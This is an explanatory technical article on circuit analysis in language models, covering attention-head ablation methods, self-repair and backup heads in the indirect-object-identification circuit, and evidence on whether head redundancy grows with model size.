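# What growing redundancy among attention heads means for circuit analysis of frontier models

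## Attention heads, circuits and ablation

In circuit analysis, a researcher picks one narrow behaviour of a language model, looks for the internal parts that produce it, and tries to describe what each part contributes. These parts are often attention heads, small units that move information from one word of a text to another. To check whether a head matters, the researcher removes it, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes.

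If removing a head from a large model does not change the output, the head may play no part in the behaviour, or it may do essential work that some other part of the model can also do. Anyone who uses head removal to find the mechanism behind a harmful behaviour, or to argue that a model has no such mechanism, needs to know which explanation is correct.

### What a head reads and writes

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers, which process each token position separately. Each layer computes an output from the vectors and adds it to them instead of overwriting them. At any depth, the vector at a position is therefore the sum of the original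 token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every later layer can use what one layer adds, unless a component in between cancels it by adding its negative.

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head assigns attention weights to the current and earlier positions, and these determine where it reads from. It takes a weighted mix of what it reads, transforms the mix with its own matrices, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues show that separate parameters control where a head reads from and what it copies, and that a layer's output is the sum of what its heads write. Removing one head is therefore a natural experiment to run, since it takes one term out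 of the sum and leaves the rest of that layer unchanged. However, later layers read the altered sum, so their outputs can change.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. The conversion is close to linear, so a researcher can calculate how much each head's output adds to the logit of the correct next token. Rushing and Nanda (2024) call this amount the head's direct effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. It excludes any effect the head has through later components.

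### Indirect object identification

The standard test case in this field is a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject.

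Wang and colleagues score the model by its logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, presumably lower because it counts any other next word as a failure.

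In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give two main reasons to measure the difference between logits rather than the probability of the right answer. First, if a component raises the logits of both names equally, such as one that detects that a name should come next, its effect cancels out. Second, heads add to logits more or less directly, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the difference can also rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, so it is worth looking at the two logits separately as well.

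### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers remove an attention head by replacing its output with another vector, because later layers still take a vector from it as input. They call this an ablation, and the usual methods differ in which information they remove.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. Later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant, which zeroing removes, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. They used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts and so removes only the information that varies across those prompts. Their reference prompts kept the sentence templates but used three unrelated names, so the replacement output for a name-producing head still indicated that a name was due, but not which one. Resample ablation uses the head's output on one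 other prompt. That value is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong sentence.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information that the head carried. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement does by making later components treat the prompt as a different one or by giving them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To estimate deletion alone, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On IOI, for the median component, this minimal damage was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resample ablation and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. They attribute the rest to spoofing. Zero, resample and mean ablation can therefore make a head look more important than it is, while a spare head elsewhere in the model makes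 it look less important, and the two errors don't necessarily cancel.

There may be no generally correct choice of ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation is appropriate if the explanation should cover how the model comes to produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should take that for granted and cover only which name. The choice can also depend on practical constraints. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, used zero ablation because the feasible versions of mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It therefore treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

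### The IOI circuit and two tests of it

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researcher, produces a given behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose for IOI contains 26 of the 144 heads. Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
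|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record at each position which token came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Read from the second "John" back to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repeat by way of the token that followed the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass the signal to the final position, steering the name movers away from "John" (S is for subject) |
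| Name movers | 3 | Read from "Mary" at the final position and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Write against the name they read, lowering the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Do little in the intact model, and copy "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. They removed all three name movers together to check that they had not missed any copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. Later researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

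The discovery affects how researchers test a circuit. The first test, faithfulness, measures whether the circuit can do the task alone. Researchers ablate every head outside the circuit and compare the remaining average logit difference, F(C), with the full model's, F(M). For the IOI circuit, the gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's 3.56. That percentage depends on what is ablated. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads, the median score was well above 100%.

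Faithfulness also cannot detect a missing redundant circuit. If a model runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds when either one works, a researcher who finds only one gets a perfect faithfulness score despite describing only half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore add a completeness criterion. For every set of heads K in the circuit C, removing K from C and removing K from the full model M should have similar results, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. The researcher's circuit fails this test when K contains all of its heads, because the remaining circuit is empty and scores nothing, while the model still has its second circuit and performs as before.

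In GPT-2 small, a simplified circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. It was the better explanation by the measure most people report, but it failed on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of heads. Their full circuit passed those tests but failed when a search chose heads one by one to make the mismatch as large as possible. The search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One such set is enough to refute completeness, but researchers cannot in practice confirm it, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit.

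The same limitation appears in tests of more recent models. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested groups of heads in Meta's open-weight Llama models, both by keeping only the group active and by removing only the group. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a comparison group labelled "near-zero" scored high when only it was active, yet removing it did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. The paper offers redundancy as one explanation for such scores.

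### The 2019 result

Concern about removable heads predates circuit analysis of language models. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) tested an English-to-French translation model by zeroing, one at a time, the 96 heads in its encoder (the part that reads the source sentence). The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those raised it. No removal changed the score by more than 0.53 points. The paper concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model".

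The same paper's experiments with joint removal show that whether a head is redundant depends on which other heads remain. Michel and colleagues could prune about 20% of the heads across the whole translation model without noticeable loss, and about 40% in BERT, a language model of the same period. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. The encoder's own heads were more expendable than most, and BLEU was still around 30 with a fifth of them left. But that was a loss of about six points, which adding up the individual effects would not have predicted, since most single removals in the encoder had left the score unchanged or slightly higher.

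These were small models by today's standards, and the purpose was to make them faster, not to explain them. The reason a head is expendable doesn't matter for pruning, but it is crucial to an explanation.

### Why a head can be removable

Ablating a head may have no effect because the head does nothing for the behaviour under study. People usually interpret a null result this way, but the conclusion applies only to the prompts tested. A head that contributes nothing to IOI may be important for closing brackets in code. Michel and colleagues repeated their removals on text from other domains and found that the effects correlated at above 0.5, so many heads could still matter in one domain and not in another.

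Ablating a head can also have little effect because another head, active at the same time, performs the same function. The duplicate token heads and induction heads of the IOI circuit overlap because both signal that "John" is a repeat. Overlap alone does not hide a head's effect. If two heads each add 1 to the logit difference, removing one lowers it by 1. The loss disappears when a later component needs only one of the two signals, which Heimersheim and Nanda compare to an OR gate. It can also disappear when the researcher measures accuracy and the remaining head is enough to keep "Mary" in front.

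Removing heads together reveals such overlap. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) examines four heads in the first layer of a transformer whose accuracy on a test task was 0.843 with all heads in place. Removing the four one at a time left accuracy between 0.596 and 0.831. One of them looked almost irrelevant by itself, since removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.012. Removing all four lowered accuracy to 0.151, a loss nearly twice the sum of the four separate losses, while removing four other heads from the same layer did not reduce accuracy.

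The remaining possibility is that the removed head did the work alone and a backup, a head that had been nearly silent, takes over after the removal. Both heads then look unimportant, the working head because the backup compensates for its loss, and the backup because removing it from the intact model changes almost nothing. Measuring the intact model more carefully does little to reveal the backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this in an artificial setting with 100 planted backups and 100 inert units. The backups' average activity rose from about 0.04 to about 0.42 once the researchers removed the unit each one backed up, while the inert units' effects were small in the intact system and stayed the same after the removal. Scores taken from the intact system separated the two groups no better than chance, but scores taken after the removal identified the backups.

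Redundancy complicates a reasonable test of a proposed circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, states that ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and lists as one of the main risks that several circuits may implement the same behaviour. If a researcher correctly identifies the three name movers in GPT-2 small and then removes them, the behaviour survives.

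## Reading the result of removing one head

Removing a head can change the output only slightly either because the head was idle or because other parts of the model compensated. To distinguish the two, Rushing and Nanda compare the change with the head's direct effect. If nothing later in the model responds to the removal, the logit of the correct token should fall by exactly the amount the head was adding to it. A smaller fall means that later components made up part of the loss.

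### Measuring self-repair

The measurement takes two runs on the same text. In the first, the researcher leaves the model intact, records the logit of the correct next token and calculates the head's direct effect. In the second, the researcher ablates the head, lets all later layers respond, and records both numbers again. Self-repair is the part of the change in the logit that the head's own change does not explain:

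self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the new logit minus the old one, and ΔDE is the head's new direct effect minus its old one. Rushing and Nanda use resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text. The replacement usually has a direct effect near zero, so ΔDE is roughly the original direct effect with its sign reversed. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it changes the logit by −0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Later components replaced 0.3 of the head's contribution, and a researcher who looks only at the output sees the logit drop by 0.2.

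An invented model with five heads shows what we can learn from each number. Head A has no role in the task. Heads B and C each add 1 to the correct logit, but a later neuron subtracts 1 only when both are active. Head D also adds 1. Head E is D's backup and adds 1 only when D is removed.

| Head removed | Role | Direct effect | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
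| B | Active duplicate of C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | Silent backup for D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Working head with a backup | 1 | 0 | 1 |

None of the four removals changes the logit. The direct effect separates the duplicate, B, from the idle head, A, and the silent backup, E, but does not distinguish A from E. That requires removing D first and then testing A and E again, which is the idea behind conditional co-ablation. B and D also have identical numbers, so the researcher can tell that something compensates for their loss but not whether it was active beforehand.

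The direct effect can also mislead, because it misses heads that work through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads, and can be large for a head that contributes nothing to the answer. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head of the second kind in the first layer of a four-layer model. Six heads in the third layer together erase about 91% of what it writes. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", its direct effect favoured "bottom" over "top". But when they gave the head unrelated text as input, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so it was not using the prompt to choose between the two words. They recommend testing a head on prompts with different correct answers, which would reveal whether it favours the same word regardless of the prompt.

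### How much repair occurs

Researchers first observed self-repair on narrow tasks such as IOI, or in experiments that removed whole layers, where it became known as the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda tested whether it also occurs when researchers remove single heads on ordinary text. They ablated heads one at a time in GPT-2 and Pythia models and in Llama-7B, on text like the models' training data, using a million tokens for the GPT-2 and Pythia models and fewer for Llama-7B. A head tends to have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all tokens would have come mostly from tokens where there was nothing to repair. They therefore averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest.

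Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was usually partial, so ablating a head still lowered the correct logit, but by less than the head's direct effect. The amount of repair also varied too much for a general rule such as "later components restore 70% of a late head's effect". When Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M, repair for the same head could range from almost none on one token to more than full on another, where the model did better without the head. For one head with substantial direct effects, the size of the direct effect barely predicted the change in the logit. An average over a dozen prompts may therefore not hold for another dozen.

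These results cover only what heads contribute directly to the output. Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation, because the same mechanisms may not apply to heads that affect the output through other components.

### What causes it

Some of the repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before the model converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the length of the vector. A head that predicts the correct token usually writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing it shortens the vector. The factor falls to S′, and the division leaves everything that remains slightly larger. For a head with no later layers to respond to its removal, Rushing and Nanda derive:

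Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term is the boost to the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution. If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect was 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′, the first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rescaling matters less for a logit difference, because it multiplies only the gap between the two logits. For the average IOI difference of 3.56, the same 2% would add back only 0.07.

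Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They warn that this figure is evidence that the mechanism exists, not a precise measurement. They had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, so the figure could also mean that rescaling makes up for more than the whole direct effect on about 30% of tokens.

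The size of this contribution also depends on how one defines a direct effect. The usual estimate holds the scaling factor fixed. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared this estimate with the effect of subtracting a head's output from the final residual stream and letting the factor change. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, the two differed by an average of 49% of the typical effect size. The difference disappeared in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. By their definition, what Rushing and Nanda count as repair by rescaling is an error in the estimated direct effect.

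Other self-repair comes from components that were partly cancelling the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often account for much of it. That layer has 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B, yet when they ablated one late head, the neuron with the largest repair effect restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible vary from text to text, however. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a researcher could not simply list the neurons and hold them fixed.

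Attention heads can cause the same kind of repair. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends back to the word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes the model less likely to repeat "love". This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on general web text.

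Head 10.7 is also one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, where the word it suppresses is the right answer. Once a researcher removes the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker and the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair by later heads on this task to the two negative heads. The backup name movers compensate differently, by attending more to "Mary" once the name movers are no longer copying it.

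Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general happens because later components were already opposing the signal, and removing the signal releases that opposition. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then changed the neurons' signal in steps, from its original value through a neutral midpoint to its value for the opposite answer. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, rather than staying flat until the signal was lost, as they would have if they only switched on at that point. Of those 68, 52 moved in the opposite direction to the signal. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved this way.

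This is good evidence that some compensation happens without a mechanism that turns on only when a component is disrupted, but it doesn't show that all self-repair has a single cause. The main experiments used one type of question, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases they checked, but in those cases they swapped one signal for another. They accept that deleting a component shrinks the residual stream, and that rescaling is then a real cause of repair.

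### The iterative inference hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that the iterative inference hypothesis explains why a model has several heads that can do the same job. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a current guess at the next token, and each layer reduces the remaining error. If a researcher removes the head that would normally copy a name, the residual stream still carries the information that a name is needed, and a later head that can copy names responds to it. Training would then not have to produce heads that serve only as backups.

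Some evidence for this comes from GPT-2 small, where the backup name movers sometimes copy names in the intact model when it processes general text. They also copy names on IOI prompts when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2 medium, Rushing and Nanda found a head that contributes less when they add its own output to its input, as one would expect if that output marked the job as done.

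They note, as evidence against the hypothesis, that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to get repaired, although this is an informal observation. The S-inhibition heads also belong to a sequence of specialised steps, which is hard to describe as repeated correction of one guess. If the hypothesis holds mainly for the last step of a task, removing a single head should be more informative about the earlier steps than about the last one.

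### How the replacement value affects the result

Zero ablation is the riskiest of the common methods. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, and zeroing can change the length of the residual stream considerably. Rushing and Nanda measured the scaling factor for one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was highest. The factor fell on 100% of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. For a head in the last layer, where only the scaling factor could respond, zeroing sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been adding to it, so the head would have looked harmful to anyone checking only the output.

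Zero ablation may also rank components incorrectly. Li and Janson compared several methods with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same IOI sentence with different names. The ranking from zero ablation correlated at 0.59 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation. Rushing and Nanda also found a head for which all three methods changed the scaling factor by similar amounts, so the choice of method does not matter equally for every head. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor at its original value.

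With mean and resample ablation, the researcher does not control how strong the intervention is. Ahmad and colleagues measure its strength relative to the difference between a component's values on a true statement and its false counterpart. If those two values are close together, replacing the component's value with an average even slightly to one side of them counts as a large intervention. In resample ablation, the strength depends on which prompt supplies the replacement. Some of the irregularity in measured self-repair may therefore come from the ablation rather than the model.

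### Whether repair is an artefact

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves. After finding the effect of rescaling, they thought many cases of self-repair might be side effects of putting a model into internal states that no input would produce. The model was never trained on such states, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works.

The concern applies to interventions on activations generally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that three common types of intervention move activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it, but if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, an apparent backup might exist only under ablation.

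Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for this problem in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the interventions that produced the expected answer depended on later neurons being outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task with one method, in which the researchers exclude the directions most likely to carry the relevant information and then search for an effective intervention. However, Liu and Chen altered or swapped activations rather than removing heads. Their test is also less reliable when each neuron stays within its usual range but the combination is unusual.

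At least some self-repair is not an artefact of this kind. Ahmad and colleagues observed compensation while keeping the altered signal between two values that real prompts had produced. The backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text in the intact model. Even when repair is an artefact, it hides the loss of the head from a researcher who measures only the output.

### When partial repair changes a circuit

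Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less damaging to circuit analysis than it first appears, because the researcher only has to decide which heads belong in the circuit, and a few heads matter far more than the rest. Suppose four heads contribute 2, 1.5, 0.05 and 0.02 to a logit, and self-repair hides 60% of each contribution. The researcher measures 0.8, 0.6, 0.02 and 0.008, and still picks the first two heads.

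This is a reasonable defence when repair is partial and the gaps between heads are large. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that it can fail for borderline heads if the amount of repair differs between them. A head that contributes 0.3 but has 80% of its effect repaired appears to contribute 0.06, less than an unrepaired head that contributes 0.1. A cutoff between 0.06 and 0.1 would keep the second head and discard the first, which contributes more.

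It also fails when repair is nearly complete, which they say may happen on narrow tasks. Their evidence that repair is partial comes from general text, but circuit analysis usually concerns one narrow behaviour. On IOI, the score barely fell when the name movers were removed, so a search based on that score could miss the heads that normally write the answer. Fine-tuning may make this worse. In preliminary results from *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair of head 9.9, one of the name movers, grew roughly linearly as a model was fine-tuned on IOI, then changed abruptly.

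The defence doesn't help detect silent backups, because removing one of them alone has almost no measurable effect. A list of heads ranked by single ablations can therefore contain the right working heads but omit the heads that would replace them.

### Small, large and reversed effects

A small effect shows that the model can do about as well on the tested prompts without the head when every other head is in place. If the head's direct effect is large, something is offsetting its loss, although later heads may instead routinely erase its output. If both effects are small, the head may be idle, serve as a backup, or contribute something constant across prompts, which mean and resample ablation preserve, as Miller and colleagues note. None of these results shows that the head has no role in the behaviour.

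A large effect is stronger evidence, because self-repair usually hides damage. The main alternative explanation is that the replacement value caused the damage by disrupting later components. If the effect remains large under both mean and resample ablation, we can reasonably conclude that the model uses the head on these prompts. The size of the effect still doesn't precisely measure the head's importance or show what the head does. When the logit falls by much more than the head's direct effect, later components probably depended on the head's output, as the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads. Self-repair is then negative, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

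A reversed effect, where the model does better without the head, shows only that the head lowered the score on those prompts or that the ablation changed something else for the better. The sign of the head's direct effect helps separate these explanations. If it was positive, the cause may be overcompensation or rescaling, and the researcher should repeat the test on more prompts and without zero ablation. If it was negative, the head directly lowered the correct answer's score on this task, but it may still be useful elsewhere. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the score of the correct name in IOI sentences, but McDougall and colleagues found that its copy suppression improves the model's predictions on general text.

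## Checking whether backup grows with model size

Self-repair already complicates head removal in GPT-2 small, and a common assumption is that the problem is worse in larger models. This assumption became familiar after Bansal and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could remove most of the heads in OPT-66B without much loss in its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. But one model cannot show a trend, and a head can be expendable without having a backup. Testing the assumption requires running the same experiment on models of different sizes.

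### Induction heads in six models

The most striking evidence for growth concerns induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removed these heads from six models and measured how well the models could still copy. (This is not the Wang who led the IOI study.)

Each prompt consisted of 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. A model cannot predict random tokens the first time, but it can copy them on the repeat. Wang measured the loss in nats. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In GPT-2 small, the average loss was 12.61 on the first block and 0.21 on the repeat. The difference of 12.40 nats is the benefit of copying, so an ablation that reduced it to 6.20 would have destroyed 50% of the copying.

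Wang first chose the five heads in each model that attended most strongly to the token after the earlier occurrence, and replaced their outputs with averages. He then removed a larger group of heads, which he had found from the model's weights alone. To find this group, he scored how well each head's output matches what each later head reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the earlier head writes to the residual stream, R is a matrix through which the later head reads from it, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is high when the later head is most sensitive to the directions in which the earlier head writes most strongly. Each pair of heads has three scores because what the later head reads can affect where it attends from, where it attends to, or what it copies.

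Most pairs of heads in a trained model score well above or below chance, so Wang compared each pair with other pairs of the same kind that were the same number of layers apart. Wang linked only the pairs whose scores were unusually high in that comparison. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 candidate links passed. Wang then used a standard community-finding algorithm to divide the heads into groups with many internal links. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the strongest induction heads. The weights show only which heads could communicate, not which do on a given prompt, so Wang used ablation to check that the group mattered for copying.

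| Model | Heads | Top five as share of all heads | Copying lost without top five | Heads in group | Copying lost without group | Copying lost without as many other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 3.5% | 60.8% | 30 | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 1.3% | 4.7% | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 184 | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 3.5% | 63.7% | 32 | 101.3% | 63.5% |
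| Pythia-160M | 144 | 3.5% | 60.0% | 25 | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 0.5% | 41.3% | 443 | 97.1% | 2.9% |

The three GPT-2 models fit the claim well. Removing the five strongest induction heads eliminates most of the copying in the small model and almost none in the other two, but removing all the induction heads ends copying in all three. Someone who tested only the top five heads in GPT-2 medium would conclude that induction heads barely matter for copying.

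However, five heads are 3.5% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small and 0.7% of those in GPT-2 large. If a larger model has more induction heads active at once, removing a fixed number of them will do less damage, even if none has a backup that becomes active only after the removal. Wang also ranked the heads by where they attend, so the top five may not be the five that contribute most to copying.

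Pythia-2.8B, the largest model in the experiment, doesn't follow the GPT-2 trend. Removing five heads reduced its copying by 41.3%, almost nine times the loss in GPT-2 medium, although the five were a much smaller share of the model's heads. Within the Pythia family, the loss fell with size, from 60.0% to 41.3%. That is a modest decline, given that the larger model has about 18 times as many parameters and seven times as many heads. Wang calls the larger models "the extreme cases of compensation", but his examples are GPT-2 medium and large, both smaller than Pythia-2.8B.

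The results of removing whole groups are also not equally clean. GPT-2 medium gives the cleanest result, because removing its group barely changed the loss on the first block, and removing 47 other heads had little effect. In GPT-2 large, the group contains a quarter of all heads, and removing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so some of the effect is general damage to the model. The model then predicted the repeat worse than the first block, which is why the measured loss of copying exceeded 100%. In GPT-Neo, even removing random heads destroyed most of the copying, so Wang treats that model as a caveat and not as evidence.

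In Pythia-2.8B, the group is so large that the comparison with other heads is more informative than the group itself. Removing 443 heads from outside the group, 43% of the model's total, destroyed only 2.9% of the copying, but those heads may have nothing to do with copying.

### Redundancy in the smallest model

In Wang's study, the best evidence of heads compensating for each other comes from GPT-2 small, because he also removed parts of its group separately. One member is a previous token head, which supplies the information that induction heads need to find what followed an earlier token. Removing it alone destroyed 1.9% of the copying. Removing 24 other members, excluding the top five, destroyed 13.5%, which is within the range of the random controls. Removing those 24 and the previous token head together destroyed 72.9%, almost five times the sum of the separate losses.

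This is what we would expect if several heads can supply the same information. When heads are tested one at a time, the previous token head looks irrelevant, even though induction depends on what it does. The result comes from the smallest GPT-2 model, so substantial redundancy doesn't require a large one. Wang did not repeat this breakdown in the larger models, so we can't tell whether the effect grows with model size.

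The same data show why adding up losses can be misleading. Wang eliminated 60.8% of the copying by removing the top five heads, 72.9% by removing the other 25, and 94.7% by removing all 30. The two separate losses add up to more than the joint loss. That can happen when two sets of heads perform successive steps of one process, since breaking either step prevents the same copying. A sum above the joint loss therefore suggests that the steps depend on each other, while a sum well below it suggests that one set can compensate for the loss of the other.

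### Removing two shared directions

Heads that can replace each other may use the same directions in the residual stream. To find such directions, Wang scored each one by summing how strongly it matches the matrices through which all heads read and write, plus the embedding and unembedding matrices. From the ten highest-scoring directions, he chose the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about token identity. He then removed both from the residual stream before every layer and before the unembedding.

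Removing the two directions destroyed between 82% and 96% of the copying in six models, including Pythia-6.9B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Removing two random directions destroyed at most 3%. In GPT-2 large, the two directions accounted for 81.8% of the copying, compared with 3.6% for the top five heads. A model with many interchangeable heads therefore need not have many interchangeable directions.

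But the intervention also damages the model's predictions on ordinary text. The loss rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models. A rise of 1.3 nats divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 3.7, and a rise of 8.1 divides it by more than 3,000. The Pythia models can then hardly predict text at all, so their failure to copy is little evidence about copying specifically. The damage is low enough to suggest that the directions matter more for copying than for everything else only in GPT-2 small and large, where it is still considerable.

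### Circuit size and individual heads

If larger models spread the same task over more components, their circuits should be larger. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tested this on Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used a fast approximation to score the connections between components, and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four tasks. The tasks were IOI, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year.

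Larger models had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of heads and MLPs in the circuit was 0.9 for the year task, 0.72 for IOI and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. But the standard Pythia suite has only six models in this range, and with so few data points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation for the year task does.

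Tigges and colleagues also found that all models except the weakest were about equally good at these tasks. The extra components in larger circuits therefore did not improve performance, which is compatible with redundancy. But a circuit can contain more heads and still make up a smaller share of the model. The 80% criterion measures only faithfulness, so if silent backup grows with model size, circuit sizes found this way would underestimate that backup.

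Their analysis of training checkpoints showed that a model can keep performing a task while the heads responsible for it change. In Pythia-160M, one head stopped acting as a name mover after about 30 billion tokens of training, but the model's performance on IOI remained stable. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences, such as "Thursday" to "Friday", lost that role just as another head gained it. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help explain this stability, but they did not test it. Circuit membership changed less during training in larger models, and the overall steps of the IOI circuit were similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

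Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, compared individual heads in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. They studied how the models distinguish two senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's vectors for the word in two sentences, and how much of the variation in human similarity ratings these distances explained. They then found heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, and disabled the parameters that determine where those heads attend.

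Disabling these heads reduced the explained variation more than disabling other heads in the same layers did, by about 0.03 in the 14M model and 0.001 in the 410M model. This 30-fold gap is just as large when we measure each loss as a share of the intact model's score, which matters because the 14M model was much worse at the task to begin with. In the layer where the 410M model did best, disabling the heads had no detectable effect.

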